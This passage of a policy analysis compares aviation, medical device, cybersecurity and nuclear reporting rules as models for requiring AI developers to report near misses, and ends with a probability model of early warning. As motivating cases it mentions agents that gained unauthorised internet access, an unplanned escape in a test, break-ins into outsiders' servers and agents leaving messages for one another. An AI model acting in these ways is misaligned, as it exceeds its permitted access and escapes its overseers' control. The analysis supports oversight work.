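The FAA also may not use a qualifying report in disciplinary action, and NASA will not hand one over (NASA, 2021). Because the waiver excludes accidents, it mainly helps people whose mistakes did little or no harm, and gives them a reason to report events they might otherwise have kept secret.

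If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, with identifying details removed, to an organisation that can fix it. One such alert in 2023 concerned the holding pattern, a loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a radio navigation beacon called Gipper. The FAA found that a pilots' chart and the controllers' chart disagreed about the pattern's direction, so a crew could have turned the opposite way from the one the controller expected. The FAA said it expected to correct the charts by 5 October.

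Another notice that year concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met official standards but that the markings could be hard to see in bad weather, so it would enlarge and move a painted "X". In both cases, the hazard NASA found was neither an accident nor a pilot's breach of a safety standard. NASA could not order either repair, because ASRS has no authority to correct hazards.

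### What the volume of reports can and cannot show

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 when it began, and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. An AI authority that copied ASRS would need enough experts to read every report, even if most led to no alert.

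Counts of voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report it. NASA also does not verify the reports in its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Air traffic controllers filed far more voluntary reports after the FAA opened a new programme for them, according to *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2012). That increase is not evidence that flying had become more dangerous. NASA called a surge in ASRS reports in 2023 a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

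Official incident counts have a similar weakness. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025 and attributes the increase since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture. A rise in AI incident reports could likewise reflect more incidents or more reporting. Whether near misses predict accidents at all is a separate dispute.

ASRS's contribution to safety is also hard to measure. NASA credits it with considerable input into changes such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts distractions for pilots at critical times. But NASA runs the system, and acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

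Confidential reports cannot replace mandatory ones. Five commenters on the 2008 proposal wanted the NTSB to rely on the airlines' voluntary programmes instead of requiring reports of collision alerts. The NTSB answered that information from these programmes was not useful for investigations without the identifying details, which had been removed. It also did not want to depend on whatever outside organisations chose to share.

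The Federal Railroad Administration set up a railway version of ASRS, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), but it has attracted much less support. Although NASA also operates C3RS, as a neutral recipient of reports, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part, according to 2022 figures that Wei and Heim cite, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

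### Should AI copy either system?

According to Wei and Heim, Shrishak (2023) proposed a voluntary system for AI modelled on the FAA's programmes. Wei and Heim explain that such a system might help because near misses far outnumber harmful events in other industries and so offer many more chances to learn. People are also less likely to report their own mistakes to an authority that might fine them. Learning and accountability therefore tend to require different designs, and they suggest that lawmakers may need a separate system for each. For example, a confidential system like Shrishak's could collect lessons, while another could take complaints from the public and let regulators audit the companies involved.

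Wei and Heim nonetheless doubt that ASRS is the right model for AI:

- **Competition.** AI developers have been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need to learn from an incident.
- **No unions.** The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes in partnership with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.
- **Many sectors.** Aviation incidents stay within one industry, whereas a general-purpose model can cause harm in a hospital, a bank and a school.
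- **Closeness to industry.** The FAA's programmes depend on close collaboration with the companies it regulates. In AI, this could lead to a regulator that serves the industry's interests.

AI incident reports would also be harder to anonymize, because there are few frontier developers. Thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, so a report of a missed altitude rarely identifies anyone once NASA has removed the names. But a report of agents taking over a dormant German wiki would point to OpenAI however carefully an analyst edited it.

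Competition may matter less than Wei and Heim suggest, because ASRS takes reports from individuals and a pilot does not need an airline's permission to file. An AI version could also begin with individual reports, without waiting for companies to join. But the FAA's main incentive would not work, because AI engineers have no licence to lose. They are more likely to fear being fired or sued for revealing company secrets. The EU's ban on retaliation by employers would be a better model if it also covered confidentiality agreements. SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrower, covering only certain staff and dangers arising from a catastrophic risk.

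Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, treats the mandatory reporting rules in aviation and nuclear power as promising templates for AI. Ortega argues that AI could soon pose threats on the scale of those in both industries, where the worst cases could kill thousands of people within months. Ortega's proposal would require frontier developers to report incidents, including some that harmed nobody, to a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could then investigate the AI system and order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

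The comparison is reasonable for the scale of harm, but it doesn't help much in judging whether developers would notice the warning signs. Ortega's proposal also gives one agency the power to both investigate and make rules, whereas in American aviation the NTSB investigates and the FAA makes the rules. Wei and Heim say companies are more willing to cooperate with the NTSB because it has no regulatory power. Developers might be less willing to help an AI investigator that could also impose costly changes on them.

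### Could a pilot's form report a new capability?

ASRS accepts reports of hazardous situations in which nothing has happened yet, so a pilot can report a confusing chart. Under the same wording, an engineer who read the break-in agent's notes and recognised a reliable method of attack could file a report that day. A customer who noticed that an agent could suddenly do something it had failed at a month earlier could report that too.

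The mandatory lists would be harder to adapt to AI, because they mostly describe equipment failures or crews ending up in the wrong place. The NTSB requires a report when a propeller blade breaks off in flight, but not when it breaks off solely because it hit the ground, since propellers aren't designed to survive that. This rule works because engineers know what a propeller should do, whereas an AI agent that has learned to break into networks may be doing everything its developer asked, and doing it better than before.

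A central office could also recognise a pattern that no single company would. Suppose employees at three developers each report that agents have started leaving messages for one another. Each report might seem like a curiosity on its own, but an analyst who saw all three could warn the whole industry. The analyst would have to ask for technical details before removing the names, because developers would need to know roughly what kind of system produced the behaviour in order to test for it.

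Someone has to notice the capability before anyone can report it. A confidential channel might have let the OpenAI team tell people outside the company what it saw in May, but nobody at Anthropic could have reported its models' break-ins before the company searched its records. Wei and Heim suggest that hazards only outside experts or red-teamers can discover may need a separate reporting channel. That channel would receive only reports of hazards those experts were given the time and access to find.

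## How do medicine, nuclear power and cybersecurity make hazards reportable by law?

Laws on medical devices, nuclear power plants and computer networks already require companies to report some dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. These laws are the best answer to the objection that hazards are too vague for a legal duty to report them, although each leaves some judgement to the company. Lawmakers have drafted such duties in four ways, which differ mainly in what a company must decide before it reports.

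| Technique | Operative words | What the company must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | "might have led" (EU Medical Device Regulation) | Could this event have ended in serious harm? |
| Recurrence | "were to recur" (21 CFR 803, on medical devices in the US) | Would serious harm be likely if the same fault happened again? |
| Listed precursor | "valid actuation" of named safety systems (10 CFR 50.72, on US nuclear plants) | Did something on the list happen? |
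| Broken assumption | "unanalyzed condition" (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) | Is the plant in a state that its safety analysis did not cover, and significantly less safe as a result? |

### Harm that might have happened

Article 2(65) of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to a death, a serious deterioration in someone's health or a serious public health threat. The Commission used almost the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, but the Council removed it. Device makers have worked under similar wording since a 1993 EU directive.

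Suppose a hospital's software for reading scans misses a tumour, but a radiologist who opens the scan for another reason sees it, and the patient is treated in time. This is not a serious incident under the AI Act's definition, but the manufacturer would probably have to report it under the Medical Device Regulation, because the error might have led to the patient's death. Manufacturers of some AI products in Europe therefore already have to report near misses.

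The manufacturer first decides whether an incident is reportable. It must report if there is a reasonable possibility that its device was involved, normally within 15 days. If it still can't tell by the deadline whether the incident is reportable, Article 87 requires it to report anyway. Under the same article, if a doctor or patient has told the authorities about an incident that the manufacturer considers minor, the manufacturer must explain its view, and an authority that rejects the explanation can demand a full report.

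Expected errors are harder to classify. If the software's documented miss rate is one tumour in 20, the manufacturer could argue that a single miss is not a malfunction. Article 88 partly addresses this problem by requiring a report when minor incidents become significantly more frequent or severe than the manufacturer had predicted, if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks.

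It is difficult to know how well manufacturers comply, because authorities cannot count near misses that nobody reports. A radiologist who corrects the software's reading, for example, may never tell anyone about the error.

### Harm that a repeat would make likely

US rules require medical device manufacturers to report some malfunctions even if no one has been harmed. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 days to report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once it has information from any source that "reasonably suggests" a device has malfunctioned and that the malfunction would be "likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" if it "were to recur". The manufacturer must also consider similar devices that it sells, so a fault that is harmless in one product can be reportable because it would be likely to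 cause death or serious injury in another.

An infusion pump might stop without sounding its alarm while a nurse is testing it with no patient connected. Under a purely counterfactual rule, the manufacturer could argue that this pump could not have hurt anyone. Under the recurrence rule, the absence of a patient doesn't matter, because the next pump to fail might be delivering a heart drug. The other phrase in the EU's regulation, "might lead", has much the same effect.

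In practice, "likely" can be quite a low threshold. UTMB's *Medical Device Failure or Malfunction Policy Term Definition*, from a university hospital in Texas, treats a malfunction as reportable if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence "is not remote". Engineers could still disagree about what is remote, particularly for a product with little history.

Part 803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also requires manufacturers to have written reporting procedures and keep files on these events. The files must document how the company decided whether an event was reportable, so an FDA inspector can check a decision not to report. An AI law could easily copy this requirement, which would give a regulator records to inspect even at a company that never files a report.

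The duty to report malfunctions took effect in December 1984, according to the Federal Register. Its four decades of use suggest that companies can apply the wording, though this is little evidence of how many malfunctions they fail to report.

Both device rules generally start from something going wrong, which limits their use for AI. UTMB defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or "otherwise perform as intended". The agent that has learned to break into networks is hard to describe as malfunctioning, because it is performing as intended and has become better at its job.

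### "Capable of causing" severe disruption

NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, is closer to AI in subject matter and distinguishes unusually clearly between hazards that companies must report and those they may report. Article 6 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, and a near miss as an event that could have compromised them but was "successfully prevented from materialising" or "did not materialise".

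Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 Directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure to report significant incidents. An incident is significant if, for example, it "has caused or is capable of causing" severe operational disruption or financial loss. Under Article 30, reporting near misses is voluntary.

Suppose an intruder logs in to a hospital's network with an administrator's stolen password, and the IT staff shut the intruder out before any files are lost. The hospital must report this because someone compromised its network and could have severely disrupted its work. If the login system had rejected the password, the hospital would have had a near miss, which it would not have had to report. The duty to report depends on whether the intruder got in, not on how close any patient came to harm.

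The organisation under attack decides whether an incident is significant. If it is, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. For cloud providers and some other digital companies, a 2024 Commission regulation counts an incident as significant if it could cause a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. National authorities supervise compliance and can impose fines, which for the most important organisations can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for writing the directive into national law, so there is little evidence yet on compliance.

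NIS2 would have limited value for revealing what AI agents can do, because the duty to report falls on the victim. Article 23 does not require a developer whose agent attacks someone else's server to report the victim's incident, and the victim may not know about it, as happened with two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered. If the agent's login fails because the server is down for maintenance, the event is probably a near miss, which the server's owner could report voluntarily but is even less likely to notice.

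### A list of warning signs

American nuclear rules avoid much of this guesswork by listing reportable events in advance, as aviation's rules do. *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72, eCFR text as of July 2026) requires plant operators to notify the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of certain "non-emergency events" within one, four or eight hours.

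One trigger for a report is the "valid actuation" of a listed safety system, roughly meaning that the system started because it was supposed to. The list includes emergency cooling, emergency power and the valves that seal off the reactor's containment building. It is specific enough to include the hydroelectric equipment that one plant, Oconee, uses instead of diesel generators.

If a storm cuts a nuclear plant off from the electricity grid and its emergency generators start, the operator has eight hours to notify the NRC. The operator has to report because it needed the generators, even if they worked perfectly and nobody was in danger.

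Operators must also report events in which emergency cooling water entered, or "should have" entered, the reactor's cooling system. Without the words "should have", the rule would miss cases in which the safety system failed to start.

The exception for tests is also worth copying. An operator does not have to report an actuation that was a planned step in a test or in running the reactor, but must report an unexpected one during a test. An equivalent AI rule would exempt a test in which a researcher asks a model to escape from a closed environment, but not OpenAI's test of July 2026, in which the escape was unplanned.

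Operators need relatively little judgment to apply these triggers because plant records usually show whether a system started. An operator can retract a notification if it later finds that the event did not qualify. NRC inspectors based at the plants provide another check.

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* gives the number of notifications per reactor from 2000 to 2022, including those that operators later retracted. Reactors averaged 0.478 notifications a year each for valid actuations of safety systems, or about one every two years. That volume is manageable, but the figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate because they count only the events that operators reported.

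In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to abolish immediate notification of all non-emergency events. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau 2024) sets out the NRC staff's compromise, which would remove six of the notification requirements, including the one for valid actuations. Operators would still have to send written reports under a separate rule, 10 CFR 50.73, and inspectors would still be on site. One staff member formally objected that the change would reduce openness and shift work from the operators to the inspectors. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a wider overhaul of its reactor rules, which would also update the reporting of non-emergency events (Hale 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

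The staff proposed keeping the immediate notification requirement for unanalyzed conditions, which depends much more on judgement than a list of reportable events does. A list is easy to apply, but it includes some events that turn out to be unimportant and omits any danger its writers did not foresee.

### A plant that no longer matches its safety analysis

Before a nuclear plant may operate, its owner must show by analysis that the plant could survive certain accidents and equipment failures. The analysis depends on assumptions, for example that a single fire cannot destroy both sets of equipment for shutting down the reactor. Under 10 CFR 50.72, the operator has eight hours to notify the NRC if anything puts the plant in an "unanalyzed condition" that makes it significantly less safe. The rule on written reports, 10 CFR 50.73, has nearly identical wording.

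The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, a supplement published in September 2024, gives the example of an operator who finds that missing fire barriers have left two sets of shutdown equipment without proper separation. The operator must report this even though there has been no fire and all the equipment works. If only one set has lost its protective wrap and the other is in a different fire area, the operator need not report it, because the separation that the plant relies on still exists.

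The operator makes this judgement, and when the NRC wrote the rule in 1983, it said that operators could use "engineering judgment and experience" to do so. It also said that it did not want reports of minor variations or of problems with single pieces of equipment. Normal wear is exempt too if the maintenance programme already allows for it.

Sometimes an operator finds something odd and needs weeks of calculation to learn whether it matters. For such cases, the NRC's guidance defines "discovery" as the moment the operator completes the evaluation that confirms the problem. Starting the reporting clock earlier had risked notifications that operators would later have to retract. In one example, an operator had confirmed leaks in four fuel assemblies and suspected leaks in 12 more. Further tests traced the odd readings to material trapped in deposits on the fuel, so there was nothing to report.

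This definition of discovery is weak because an operator that evaluates slowly also reports slowly. The only safeguard in the guidance is that the effort put into evaluation should be proportionate to the possible danger. California's SB 53 leaves room for a similar delay, while the reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois is stricter than the nuclear rule.

If an operator first concludes that a condition is acceptable and a revised analysis shows otherwise, the reporting deadline is counted from the revised analysis. The operator must report any condition that existed within the three years before discovery, even if it has since ended. A similar AI rule would cover a developer that searches its old test records and finds an escape that happened three months earlier, as Anthropic did.

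The NRC developed this trigger partly by dropping a broader one. Operators once had to report whenever a plant was "outside the design basis", meaning the conditions its designers had planned for. The NRC recommended removing that requirement because some of the reports had little safety significance, and the current rule omits it. Around the same time, the agency proposed a trigger for components whose performance was "significantly degraded" by a problem that might affect similar components, but commenters objected, according to the Federal Register (2000).

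The remaining trigger produced 0.262 notifications per reactor per year between 2000 and 2022, or about one every four years. This suggests that a trigger based on broken assumptions need not overwhelm a regulator with reports, at least in an industry where the safety analysis is detailed and plants change slowly. The figure doesn't include unanalyzed conditions that nobody found.

A newer set of rules, written for more varied reactor designs, makes the comparison more exact by referring to a plant "in a condition not analyzed under § 53.450" (eCFR). Because the trigger cites the section that requires the analysis, the operator and the NRC can settle part of any dispute by checking the same document.

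### Why the broken assumption comes closest to a new capability

An AI system whose capabilities now exceed what its assessment found resembles the case of the missing fire barrier. In both cases, someone judged a system safe based on a belief about it that is now false, even though no harm has occurred yet and nothing has broken down in the ordinary sense.

Suppose the company with the break-in agent assessed it in January and concluded that it could find weak points in a network but not exploit them reliably. The company therefore let it run without a person watching. In June an engineer reads the agent's notes and finds a method of exploiting weak points that works nearly every time. Under an AI version of the nuclear rule, the agent would be in an unanalyzed condition, and the company would have to report it if this significantly reduced safety.

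The table applies AI versions of all four techniques to this agent and to what OpenAI's staff saw in May 2026, when agents gained internet access they were not supposed to have.

| Technique | The agent's method works on practice machines | OpenAI's agents get online in May |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Probably not reportable, because nothing has gone wrong | Reportable if the access might have led to serious harm |
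| Recurrence | Probably not reportable, because the agent has not malfunctioned | Reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause serious harm |
| Listed precursor | Reportable only if the list names this capability | Reportable if the list includes getting past a network restriction |
| Broken assumption | Reportable if the assessment relied on the agent lacking such a method and safety is significantly worse | Reportable if the assessment relied on the agents staying offline and safety is significantly worse |

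All four could have worked in OpenAI's case if the company had understood what its team saw. Only the last reliably covers the agent on the practice machines, because it doesn't require an event, a malfunction or a skill that was listed in advance. A list could include "reliably breaks into networks", but its drafters would have to think of every dangerous skill before an agent learned it.

The nuclear version also removes one reason to avoid testing. If the reporting deadline runs from the June evaluation, whatever the January one found, a company can retest its agent without admitting that its report is late. It still has an incentive not to test, because an assumption isn't officially broken until someone checks it.

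The comparison is weaker still because the NRC licenses plants and can judge whether their safety analyses are good enough, whereas AI developers largely write their own assessments, and a vague assessment is hard to contradict. A developer that wrote only that its agent "may have some offensive capability" could say in June that the new method was within its expectations. It could also assume the worst from the start, as a developer can under the EU's Code of Practice, and report nothing as long as its safeguards seemed to hold. Some proposals for AI would therefore tie reporting to a formal safety case, but someone other than the developer would still have to check that the case made claims specific enough to be proved wrong.

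Nuclear operators have another duty that would suit AI and depends less on the quality of the original analysis. Once an operator has notified the NRC of an event, it must immediately report the results of later evaluations and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". Engineers who saw agents leaving messages for one another in May might not have known which assumption had failed or how dangerous the failure was, but they could have reported that they did not understand what the agents were doing.

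## Do near misses predict serious harm, and what does wider reporting cost?

Near misses seem to predict serious harm mainly when they could have caused it themselves. The best-known evidence for a link is a 1930s ratio of harmless accidents to injuries. That ratio is unreliable, but later data from mines and railways give some support for a link. A duty to report only incidents that cause harm is easier to enforce and produces fewer reports, although hospitals miss many harmful events too. A simple probability model suggests that near-miss reports would usually reveal a danger that seldom causes harm when it appears, but rarely one that causes harm at once.

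### Heinrich's ratio

The argument that near misses offer many more chances to learn than accidents assumes that both have the same causes. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

The argument goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. Heinrich estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He also claimed that all three groups mostly have the same causes. Safety managers have drawn the numbers as a triangle ever since.

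Nobody can check the research behind Heinrich's ratio. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, looked for the original research and learned from Dan Petersen, a co-author of the fifth edition, that even he had only the earlier editions. Heinrich's description of the 330 accidents also changed without explanation. In the first edition they "all have the same cause", in the second they are "of the same kind", and in the third they also involve the same person. The fourth edition, published 28 years after the first, mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. At Heinrich's ratio, over 4,500 of those would have been accidents that injured nobody, and Manuele doubts that anyone kept files on that many.

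People also misread Heinrich's ratio, which does not estimate how many near misses come before a death. He counted as "major" any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and most of these were not deaths, fractures or amputations.

Other researchers found very different ratios. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, describes Frank Bird's 1976 analysis of about 1.75 million accident reports, which found 600 incidents without visible damage for each serious injury. A West German analysis found 70,000 near accidents for each death. *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?* (2008) reports that the ratio varied widely in studies of medication errors and in emergency department data, and changed systematically in British road accidents.

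Some variation is inevitable, because hazards differ in how often people escape with little or no injury. Manuele points out that, by Heinrich's ratio, a builder who falls from the tenth floor would have a ten-in-eleven chance of being unhurt. Wright notes that railway maintenance workers tend to have either a near miss or a fatal accident.

Reducing minor accidents also does not reduce serious ones by the same proportion. Manuele cites American insurance data showing that, between 1999 and 2003, workers' compensation claims under $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims of $10,000 to $50,000 and about five times as much as claims above $50,000. Serious injuries became less common, but a company that judged its safety by its minor injuries would have overestimated its progress.

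### When minor and serious events share causes

The stability of the ratio between minor and serious events does not establish whether they have the same causes. Wright argues that many researchers have confused these two questions. To test whether the causes are the same, she sorted 240 events from one British railway company into those that killed or injured someone, those that only caused damage, and near misses. She then compared how often each of 21 causal factors appeared in each group. Only three differed significantly: knowledge-based errors, training and procedures.

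Wright calls this "qualified support" for common causes. The sample came from a single company and was small enough to miss some real differences. But *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents* (Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf, 2007) found that accidents and near misses involving trains that passed red signals on Dutch railways also had the same causes.

Studies of workplaces more generally have found larger differences. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that they differed in type and contributing factors. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, which Petersen co-wrote, rejected the claim that minor and severe injuries have common causes. It noted that electricity accounted for 13% of deaths and permanent total disabilities but a negligible share of temporary injuries.

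Wright cites a 1993 study that found little or no correlation between injuries that kept workers off the job and leaks of hazardous material. At one Dutch chemical plant, nearly all such injuries happened during activities like walking around the site and using the stairs. Better handrails could have prevented many of them but would not have made an explosion any less likely.

The safety researcher Andrew Hale, whose work Wright discusses, offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. A near miss is likely to share causes with a serious accident if it is an early stage of the same sequence of events. When a train passes a red signal, which can lead to a collision, the driver's mistake may be the same whether or not another train is in the way. A fall on the stairs is not an early stage of a chemical leak, so the two are less likely to share causes.

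The largest of these data sets gives a similar result. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the events at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. The table gives the change in the odds of a death for each additional event.

| Event in the previous year | On its own | After allowing for hours worked and the other events |
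|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times the odds | 37% higher |
| Injury that led to lost or restricted working days | 10% higher | No significant effect |
| Other reportable injury | 19% higher | No significant effect |
| Reportable event without injury | 8% higher | 2% higher |

Events that hurt nobody still predicted deaths after these adjustments, while most kinds of injury did not. This is probably because the federal list of harmless events that mines have to report includes unplanned explosions, roof falls, floods and failures of hoisting equipment, any of which could have killed someone. But an effect of 2% per event is small, and some mines may be more dangerous than others in ways that hours worked do not capture.

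Nobody has comparable data for AI, and Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. If the pattern from mines and railways holds, a chatbot's harmless wrong answers would be weak evidence about the risk of a computer break-in. Much stronger evidence would be an agent that obtains a stranger's password and fails to log in only because the server is down, since it has already completed most of the steps.

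### Near misses as reassurance

People often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who didn't. They felt safer, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

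How people describe the event can reverse this effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricanes and deep-water drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. A report form could therefore include a question about what would have happened if the last safeguard had failed.

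Companies seem to make the same mistake. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed data on American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear warning signs.

This weakens the case for leaving near misses to a company's own judgement, but it also limits what a reporting duty can achieve, because the staff who have to file the report are the people most likely to feel reassured by a near miss. OpenAI's leaders, for example, let testing resume after the warning signs of early July 2026. A report might have shown the same facts to someone with no stake in the test, but only if somebody at OpenAI had thought them worth reporting.

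### The case for requiring harm

A harm-based definition makes it easier to prove that a company broke the law. Harm usually leaves evidence outside the company's control, such as a patient's medical record, an insurance claim or a customer with missing files. The only trace of a near miss may be a line in the company's own log. If the company says nothing, a regulator may never learn about the near miss, and companies that report theirs will appear more dangerous than companies that hide them.

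Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires, but potential harm is hard to judge consistently. Wright helped develop a confidential reporting system for British railways that asked staff to rate how badly each incident could have ended. Staff rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal. Wright suggests that some exaggerated so that managers would take them seriously, while others imagined every possible failure happening at once. The system's administrators tried a rating scale of their own, but it proved unreliable. A fine of up to $1 million would be hard to justify if it depended on such an inconsistent judgement.

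But people disagree about harm too. Reviewers for HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these events, and 154 hospitals answered about 266 of them. The hospitals had missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%.

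HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* attributes much of this failure to narrow definitions of harm. In 46% of the missed cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm. In another 18%, recording such events was not the hospital's standard practice. The report recommends that federal agencies agree on a common definition of harm.

Legal duties to report harm did not work well either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five. The sample is very small, but it suggests that hospitals do not always report harm even when they know about it and the law requires a report.

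An earlier study by HHS OIG suggests how much clearer definitions could help. Hospital systems had recorded only 14% of harm events. Staff did not recognise 61% as reportable, and did not report the other 25% even though they commonly reported events of that kind. If staff had recognised every event as reportable and reported them at the same rate as those they did recognise, the systems would have recorded about 36%, a large improvement that would still have left most events unrecorded.

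Wei and Heim report that carmakers exploited unclear American vehicle safety rules, and that one of them later voluntarily recalled cars for the same defect it had disputed. The rules concerned defects, which are hazards, so the case supports the argument for legal certainty. It also supports regulating defects, since the cars needed repair.

The last objection is that wider reporting would produce too many reports. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring of AI systems already produces so many alerts that human staff struggle to check them. Agents could add many more. If a developer ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 included an attempt to get around a restriction, a duty to report every attempt would require that developer to file 100 reports a day. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether repeated failures of the same kind should count as one incident or many. Counting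 them as one would remove most of these reports.

The number of reports depends heavily on how the reporting duty is worded. Anthropic searched more than 140,000 test runs and found only three break-ins. Including failed attempts would have raised the total, but a duty limited to attempts on outsiders' systems would still exclude most of what monitoring software flags. American nuclear rules list specific events and also produce a manageable number of reports.

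Data breach laws suggest that a duty to report can start before the final harm and still be enforceable. These laws generally require a company to report a theft of personal data even if the thief has not yet used the data. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred companies from unsafe practices. A data theft is a better trigger for reporting than a general increase in risk because it is a specific event that investigators can often prove.

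The case for requiring harm is therefore strongest against broad definitions under which companies must estimate risk, and much weaker against a list of specific events. A law could fine companies for concealing harm and protect those that report near misses, though it would then rely partly on companies' goodwill for the earliest warnings. Wei and Heim found a consensus that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, since they harmed nobody.

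### A simple model of early warning

A short calculation shows when near-miss reports are likely to arrive in time. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous capability that nobody has reported. Each time the capability shows itself, it causes harm with probability p. If it causes no harm, somebody reports it with probability r. Each appearance therefore has three possible outcomes:

- harm, with probability p
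- a report without harm, with probability r(1 − p)
- neither, with probability (1 − r)(1 − p), in which case the capability stays hidden until it next appears

The process continues until there is either a report or harm. The chance that the report comes first is the probability of a report divided by the combined probability of a report or harm:

**r(1 − p) / (p + r(1 − p))**

| Chance that a harmless appearance is reported (r) | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
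|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, a purely harm-based rule | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 8% | 1% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% | 31% | 5% |
| 50% | Over 99% | 98% | 82% | 33% |
| 100% | Over 99% | 99% | 90% | 50% |

A reporting rate of 5% is not especially pessimistic. *Epidemiology of patient safety incidents in a long-term rehabilitative hospital* puts the share of harmful events that voluntary hospital reporting collects at around 1% to 10%, and staff may well report harmless events less often. Still, a 5% rate would usually be enough to reveal the capability if it caused harm only once in 100 appearances, because there would be many chances to report it.

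The result also depends on what counts as harm. Suppose, for illustration, that Heinrich's ratio were correct and that people reported 5% of the accidents that didn't count as harm. The chance of a report before the first harm would be 94% if only major injuries counted as harm, but 33% if any injury did.

The row for a purely harm-based rule contains only zeros because the rule requires no report until harm occurs. But companies sometimes disclose harmless events voluntarily, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in July 2026. If they would report 2% of harmless appearances without a law and 5% with one, the law would raise the chance of an early report at p = 1% from 66% to 83%, a benefit of 17 percentage points.

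### Where the model is too optimistic

The model assumes that p and r stay constant and that each appearance is independent of the last. Both assumptions probably make near-miss reporting look better than it is. An agent that learns from its failures may become more likely to cause harm with each appearance. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments suggest that staff who have repeatedly seen the same odd behaviour without consequences may become less likely to report it.

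The chance of an early report also depends on how much reporting rates differ between developers. Suppose half of all developers report 10% of harmless appearances and the other half report none. The average is still 5%, but if a capability appears at only one developer, the chance of an early report at p = 1% falls from 83% to 45%. This is because half of developers would report no harmless appearances, however often the capability appeared.

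The reporting rate, r, also depends on several steps. If staff notice half of all appearances, recognise half of those as important and report a fifth of those, r is 5%. Until Anthropic noticed its earliest incident, r was effectively zero. A legal duty mainly affects the last step, reporting.

A report also has to lead to action. At p = 1%, if the capability appeared 100 more times while a regulator and the developer were deciding what to do, the chance of at least one harmful event would be 63%. Software agents can act far more often than aircraft fly or surgeons operate, so the capability may appear many more times within a deadline of 15 days, or even 72 hours.

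The model suggests one good defence of harm-based definitions, which is that minor harms can serve as the warning if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose each appearance has a 10% chance of causing minor harm and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and companies report a third of the minor harms, the same proportion as the hospitals with a legal duty to report. The chance of a report before the first catastrophe would be about 97%. This works only if minor harms are reportable under the law, and SB 53 doesn't cover minor property damage.

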